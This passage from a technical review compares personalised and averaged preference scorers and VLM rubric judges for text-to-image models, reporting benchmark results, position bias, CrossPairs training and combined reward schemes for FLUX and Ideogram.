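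The researchers also used the scores to improve images. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt, and the program kept the version whose image scored highest. They did this for six people from the training data and collected 7,650 comparisons. On the Elo scale, where a higher rating means more wins, images optimised for the viewer's own taste scored 1,065, compared with 1,038 for images optimised for someone else, 1,016 for the original images and 959 for images optimised for HPSv3.

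The 27-point gap between the first two means, on the usual Elo scale, that people would choose the image made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Changes that also pleased people with other tastes account for 22 points of the 49-point gain over the original images. HPSv3's poor result is therefore not good evidence against shared taste. The images optimised for it became oversaturated, so the optimisation may have exploited errors in its scoring instead of finding what most people like.

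A system that asks people what they want doesn't need a history of their preferences. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows users options for an unclear part of their request and picks the questions likely to reduce its uncertainty most. For a hiking app's icon, it might offer a mountain, boots or a backpack. In a study with 128 participants, people rated how well the images matched their intentions 19.8% higher than when they wrote prompts themselves. The answers show what someone wants from one picture, which may differ from their usual taste.

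### Krea's argument against averaging

In July 2025 the team at Krea, which makes image-generation tools, argued that developers shouldn't pool people's tastes (quoted in dbreunig, 2025, *the rise of opinionated models*). They accept that large, varied datasets help with anatomy, text and prompt adherence, where there is a right answer. But they say it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". If one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings, they argue, a model trained on both users' choices won't be biased enough towards either style to make either of them happy.

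The score fails differently when there are options between vivid and muted colours, because a compromise wins instead of the majority getting exactly what it wants. Suppose people's ideal colour strengths range evenly from 0 to 10, and everyone prefers the image closer to their ideal. The 65% of people whose ideal is below 6.5 prefer an image at 5 to one at 8, and a majority also prefers 5 to every other level. The score therefore peaks at 5, although only a fifth of people have an ideal within one point of it.

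Krea instead chose one taste and trained FLUX.1 Krea towards it. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than a million carefully selected images worked better than larger mixed collections, and that public preference datasets encouraged symmetry, soft textures and bland composition. A model trained towards one taste can have a stronger character than a compromise, but it still won't suit everyone. If the chosen taste is for muted colours, the 60% who prefer vivid ones lose out instead. People benefit most if they can choose between several such models.

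Krea later put more emphasis on control. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a generator meant to cover many styles, where users can show the look they want with reference images. They still train it with a general aesthetic scorer, alongside rewards for prompt adherence, readable text and freedom from artifacts. They also train a separate model to expand short prompts, partly with a reward for variety. When they made that reward too small, the images quickly became less varied. Guo has similarly called for letting users control how strongly preference training affects their images.

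### The case for an average

An average is the right target when the question is about a group. A company choosing one image for an advertisement needs to know what most viewers will prefer, and one person's taste is a poor guide to that. In the example of vivid and muted colours, a randomly chosen person picks the majority's favourite 60% of the time, while an accurate average score always does. Real scorers are less reliable. HPSv3, for example, matched the combined rankings in HPD v2 on 85.4% of pairs.

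An average score is also stable because it combines many people's choices. One careless click hardly affects it, whereas a profile based on 15 ratings can change noticeably with each one. The average requires no ratings or personal details from the user, and a developer can train a generator on it once for everybody.

A single score averages the preferences of its annotators, who may not resemble the users. When Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA's predictions to optimise images for different age groups, the images for younger people were more saturated. The researchers suggest that general scorers favour saturation because of who labelled their data. HPSv3's annotators were mostly under 40, which fits this explanation, but people of different ages didn't vote on the optimised images, so the difference in saturation is only predicted to match their preferences.

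A general scorer and a personal one can work together. The general scorer can penalise malformed hands and wrong objects, which nearly everyone dislikes unless they asked for them, while the personal one adjusts the score for the user's taste in colour, lighting and composition. New users' scores would start from average preferences and become more personal as they rated more images.

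## Do judges that reason in words track people better?

A scorer such as HPSv3 returns a number without a reason. If it gives one picture 9 and another 7, readers can't tell from the scores whether the difference comes from the lighting or a missing object. A vision-language model can write out a comparison or answer questions about each image, so people can check the basis of its judgement. There are several ways to turn that text into the reward needed to rank images or train a generator.

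### Turning text into a reward

Su and colleagues describe UnifiedReward as a VLM trained on ratings of single images and on comparisons between two images. Given one image, it writes a whole-number rating, which a program extracts from the text and uses as the reward.

UnifiedReward-Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its developers used reinforcement learning to strengthen that reasoning. They trained it only to compare two images, so it picks one of the pair, and methods such as Pref-GRPO convert these choices into win rates. When Su and colleagues used it to rate single images instead, the ratings matched people's choices on only 53.6% of ImageReward's test pairs, compared with 60.0% for UnifiedReward and 57.1% for CLIP.

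Two methods from May 2026 leave the VLM's weights unchanged and give it written criteria, or rubrics, derived from people's choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) calls its method ARR. It builds a rubric in three steps:

1. A VLM sees a preference pair and the human label, and writes five candidate rubrics that could explain the choice.
2. A separate call checks whether each rubric leads to the same choice. If not, the VLM revises the rubric up to five times and then discards it. About 87% pass the first check, and fewer than 4% end up discarded.
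3. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one, which the judge then uses for every prompt.

As few as 100 pairs are enough for this. To train a generator, the program makes two images for a prompt, and the VLM picks the better one under the rubric. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −0.1, however close the decision was.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, judge each image separately. They start from 256 preference pairs and have Gemini 3 Flash explain the choices and extract general rules. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks every image against every rule, and the probability of the answer "Yes" becomes that rule's score. The reward is a weighted sum:

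score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀, where p is the probability of "Yes"

This resembles VisionReward's score, but the method also learns which questions to use. It fits the weights with a Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on their total size, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. Only rules with positive weights remain, up to about 20. The program then finds pairs that these rules rank wrongly, prompts Gemini to identify what they miss, adds new rules and refits the weights. It repeats this process for ten rounds.

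Suppose two rules have weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Image A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 on them, and image B has 0.6 and 0.8. A scores 1.75 and B scores 1.70, so the predicted preference for A is only 51%. A yes-or-no answer would not have shown how close the two images were.

### What the rubrics say

Written rules make a judge's biases easier to see. Kao and colleagues learned a set of rules for Qwen3-VL-8B from HPSv3's data. The rule with the largest weight (1.52) favours realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. Another, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when one image is much more attractive. Other rules favour following the prompt, including one with a weight of 0.50 for showing every requested object. But a rule against leaving out objects to make a scene more appealing has a weight of only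 0.02. The rules therefore reproduce some of the preference for attractive images that the scorers learned from the same kind of data.

Some rules also seem to come from single examples. For a larger judge trained on Pick-a-Pic data, the highest weight goes to a rule about the materials of well-known objects, such as the brushed steel of a DeLorean car. The judge answers "Yes" when a rule mentions something the prompt doesn't, so a rule this specific may make no difference for most images.

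ARR's published rubric for text-to-image generation has ten themes, including lighting, texture, anatomy, composition and legible text. None covers whether the image shows the requested objects. The judge sees the prompt but is instructed to focus on quality under the rubric. Several criteria favour realism, such as natural imperfections in surfaces, which could count against a flat cartoon even if the prompt requested one.

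### Results on the same benchmarks

The table gives preference accuracy in percent, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports it. The general-purpose VLMs each compared two images, with and without ARR's rubric:

| Judge | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.0 | 59.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 57.6 |
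| Qwen3-VL-8B with rubric | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 with rubric | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with rubric | 78.3 | 78.9 |

HPSv3 does as well as Gemini judging without a rubric on HPDv3, but is almost 15 points behind it on Multimodal RewardBench 2. HPSv3's accuracy falls by 16.7 points between the two benchmarks, while Gemini's falls by 1.5. HPDv3's test pairs resemble HPSv3's training data. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has newer images and harder prompts that are unlike that data, and Gemini's broader training probably helps it judge them. Multimodal RewardBench 2 also leaves out easy pairs, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary images.

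The results don't show that reasoning in words makes a judge track people better. Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is close to HPSv3 in size, is 9.7 points behind HPSv3 on HPDv3 and 2.6 points behind on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Using a stronger VLM helps more than adding a rubric. Replacing Qwen with Gemini adds 17.5 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, while giving Qwen a rubric adds 5.1. Nobody has published a scorer built by training Gemini on preference pairs, so we can't tell how well Gemini would do if it output only a number.

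Still, the rubrics helped every VLM on both benchmarks. Kao and colleagues found a similar benefit with their own method, whose rules raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 to 62.5%, from 59.4% when it compared the images directly. Gemini 3 Flash gained only 0.6 points, from 70.8% to 71.4%, well within the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

A rubric can help a model that didn't write it. In a separate experiment on HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one written by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with its own. These figures differ by almost a point from those in the table, so the published spread of 0.1 to 0.4 points between repeated runs understates how much results vary between experiments.

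### Image order, ties and computing cost

A judge that compares two images may favour one because of its position. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 91.7% of pairs in the benchmark's original order and on 61.5% when the researchers swapped the images. The 76.6% in the table is the average of these. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B had gaps of 33 and 35 points, so using a stronger model hardly reduced the problem.

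The gap also suggests that the benchmark usually lists the preferred image in the same position. If the position were random, favouring one side would lower both figures equally. A researcher who tested only the original order would therefore greatly overestimate the judges. Given the two figures, Gemini must have been right in both orders on 53% to 62% of pairs. Pointwise scorers avoid this problem because they score each image separately.

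ARR's ordinary rubric reduced Gemini's gap only from 30.2 to 27.8 points. In another version, the VLM also saw examples of people's choices, with reasons, from the benchmark's training data. This cut the gap to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy to 90.8%, above HPSv3++'s 86.7%. However, the published figures for this version cover only HPDv3, and the examples give it some of the advantage that HPSv3 has on its own data.

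Judging images one at a time creates a different problem, because coarse ratings produce ties. Kao and colleagues report accuracy with ties counted as wrong and as half right. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-8B without rules scores 26.5% and 58.0%, so it tied on 63% of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash tied on 51%. When the ratings differed, the two models were right 72% and 75% of the time, respectively. The judges could often identify the better image, but their ratings were too coarse to show it. Adding up 20 probabilities largely solves this problem.

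It also makes judging take much more computation. Kao and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 21 times as much computation per image as a VLM-based scorer and about 3,400 times as much as a CLIP-based one. Each round of their generator training uses 48 prompts with 24 images each, which requires the judge to answer 23,040 questions. Creating the rules needs relatively little computation and takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

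A pairwise judge needs more compute as the number of images per prompt grows, especially if it compares every pair in both orders. ARR limits the compute by generating only two images per prompt, but each image is then compared with only one other.

### Training generators on written judgements

Training FLUX.1-dev on Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices raised its GenEval accuracy from 66% to 77% without a rubric and to 80% with ARR's rubric. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, its score rose from 61.0 to 64.8 without the rubric and to 65.9 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a strong VLM as the judge. Neither benchmark includes votes from people.

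Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using either their rules or HPSv3 as the reward. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, training with HPSv3 lowered the generator's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training with the rules raised it to 62.7. On TIIF, another test of following instructions, both rewards raised the score, from 65.3 to 68.8 with HPSv3 and to 71.6 with the rules. Given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the HPSv3-trained generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt.

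They also asked 30 graduate students to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the original generator, and the others came from versions trained on a scorer, an earlier set of rules and the new rules. The students chose the image from the version trained on the new rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The published confidence interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because there were only 20 prompts, and a few that happened to suit one generator could affect many votes.

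### Does preference training weaken visual reasoning?

Written judgements may help partly because they rely on skills that preference training can damage. Su and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-2B, a VLM with about 2 billion weights. Training it on ImageReward's data raised its score on ImageReward's preference pairs from 55.3% to 66.3%, but lowered its average on tests of composition, position and counting from 85.4% to 78.4%. Training fewer layers or averaging the old and new weights did little to prevent the drop.

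They report a larger drop for HPSv3, from 89.4% to 76.5%, but this comparison is less reliable because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, while Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from Qwen2-VL. Some of the difference could therefore come from comparing HPSv3 with a newer model.

Keeping the VLM's probability of answering "Yes" as the score preserved most of its visual skill, but accuracy on preferences was about 2 points lower. The formula may be partly responsible, because it puts the difference between two of these probabilities directly into the Bradley-Terry model. That difference can't exceed 1, so the predicted preference can't exceed about 73%, even when nearly everyone prefers the same image.

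Their solution, CrossPairs, keeps the single score and changes the training data. An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two images, so a scorer can often find the winner from its looks. A CrossPair has one image and two prompts, one of which is wrong. If a score consists of a part g for the image's looks and a part f for its match with the prompt, then

score gap = [g(image) + f(image, right prompt)] − [g(image) + f(image, wrong prompt)]

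Appearance affects both scores in a pair equally, so the scorer can reduce the loss only by getting better at matching the image to the prompt. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets by swapping colours, reversing "left" and "right" or changing a count by one. They mixed these with about 120,000 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data.

The resulting scorer averaged 85.3% on the visual tests and still reached 66.3% on ImageReward's pairs. The visual tests use the same one-image format as the new training data, which may have helped the scorer. But it also improved from 62.4% to 68.0% on pairs of generated images that people labelled for prompt adherence. A scorer that outputs a single number can therefore keep much of a VLM's visual skill if its training data requires that skill.

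Su and colleagues then used different scorers to pick the best of 50 images for each GenEval prompt. The table shows how often the chosen image was correct, in percent:

| Scorer | SD-Turbo | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| ImageReward | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| PickScore | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| HPSv3 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| VQAScore | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.0 | 74.5 |
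| Trained with CrossPairs | 64.5 | 78.1 |

A developer can't assume that the best scorer for one generator will be the best for another. CLIP ranks last on SD-Turbo and second on FLUX.1-schnell, while PickScore drops from sixth to last. Many of the gaps are small, but PickScore beats CLIP by 2.7 points on SD-Turbo and trails it by 4.1 on FLUX.1-schnell. The order also depends on the number of images: with 16 images from SD-Turbo, CLIP is slightly ahead of PickScore, at 57.4% to 56.7%.

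GenEval tests skills close to those that CrossPairs teach. The results don't show which images people would prefer.

CrossPairs made much more difference in training than in best-of-n selection. Leaving them out of the scorer's data lowered best-of-n accuracy only slightly, and not in every case. But when the researchers used each scorer to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image model's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to 39% after 50 with the scorer that lacked CrossPairs, and rose to 61.5% with the one that had them. Similar results in best-of-n selection are therefore weak evidence that two scorers will be equally good for training.

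### Combining a preference score with checklists

Developers can also use a preference scorer for overall appeal and a VLM for checks the scorer does badly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tests this combination on two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

Its preference scorer adds a single output to Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM with 27 billion weights, and learns from about 5 million Arena votes in one pass. The brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images each vary randomly by up to 5%, and the added noise averages about one step on a 255-step brightness scale. These small changes could stop the scorer from relying on tiny differences, but probably not from preferring an image that is clearly more saturated. The study doesn't compare the scorer with one trained without them.

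Three kinds of VLM check accompany the preference score:

- **Faithfulness:** Gemini writes about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, questions about its colour or position automatically count as "no".
- **Constraints:** These questions ask whether the image contains things the user didn't want. They apply only to prompts that Gemini labels as strict, about 31% of the total. A request for a spaceship with "no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention.
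- **Hacking checks:** One looks for garbled text. The other compares the image with the original generator's version to see whether an illustration has drifted towards a photograph.

The researchers chose the hacking checks after examining 205 failures of a generator trained without them, so the checks cover only faults they had already noticed.

The program rescales the preference, faithfulness and constraint scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no reward dominates because of its units. It then adds them with equal weights. If a hacking check finds a fault, the program sets any positive preference score to zero. For example, garbled text would reduce a preference score of 1.5 to 0 but leave a score of −0.5 unchanged. Passing a check adds nothing to the reward, so the generator can't raise its reward by producing dull images that avoid the faults.

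The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original, in percent, with either the Arena scorer or PickScore as the preference reward:

| Training | Arena scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Adding constraints for all prompts | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Adding constraints for strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |
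| Strict constraints and hacking checks | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Same, but rewarding images that pass the checks | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| Average of two trained versions | 66.0 | 62.6 |

Training on preference alone brought no clear improvement, even with a reward based on 5 million votes. Training on faithfulness alone did worse, with a win rate of 36.6%, so both rewards are needed. On Ideogram 4, every trained version also had a reward for correct text. The version trained with only that reward and the Arena scorer won 26.6% of comparisons with the original, while the version that also had faithfulness and strict constraints won 55.3%.

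The hacking checks didn't raise the overall win rate, but the versions trained with and without them failed on mostly different prompts. They clearly lost to the original on 234 and 204 prompts, with only 92 in common. Averaging the two versions' weights gave the best result in the table.

Each win rate has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points, and all are slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of five saved versions using the same judge and prompts. With Gemini as the judge, the final version trained with the Arena scorer had a higher win rate than the one trained with PickScore (66.0% against 62.6%), but with GPT-5.4 the PickScore version did better (62.3% against 57.2%). Because the judges disagree, it is unclear whether the much larger set of votes produced a better reward.

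Blind human votes on Arena's leaderboard provide stronger evidence. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, so people would prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points, which implies a preference rate of about 53%. These votes support the combined method, but they don't show how much each part contributed. FLUX.2-dev had already reached 1,190 without the hacking checks or the averaging, and the remaining 12 points are within the margin of error. The public never voted on a version trained on preference alone. Most of the researchers work at Arena, and the scorer learned from Arena's voters, so people elsewhere may see a smaller improvement.
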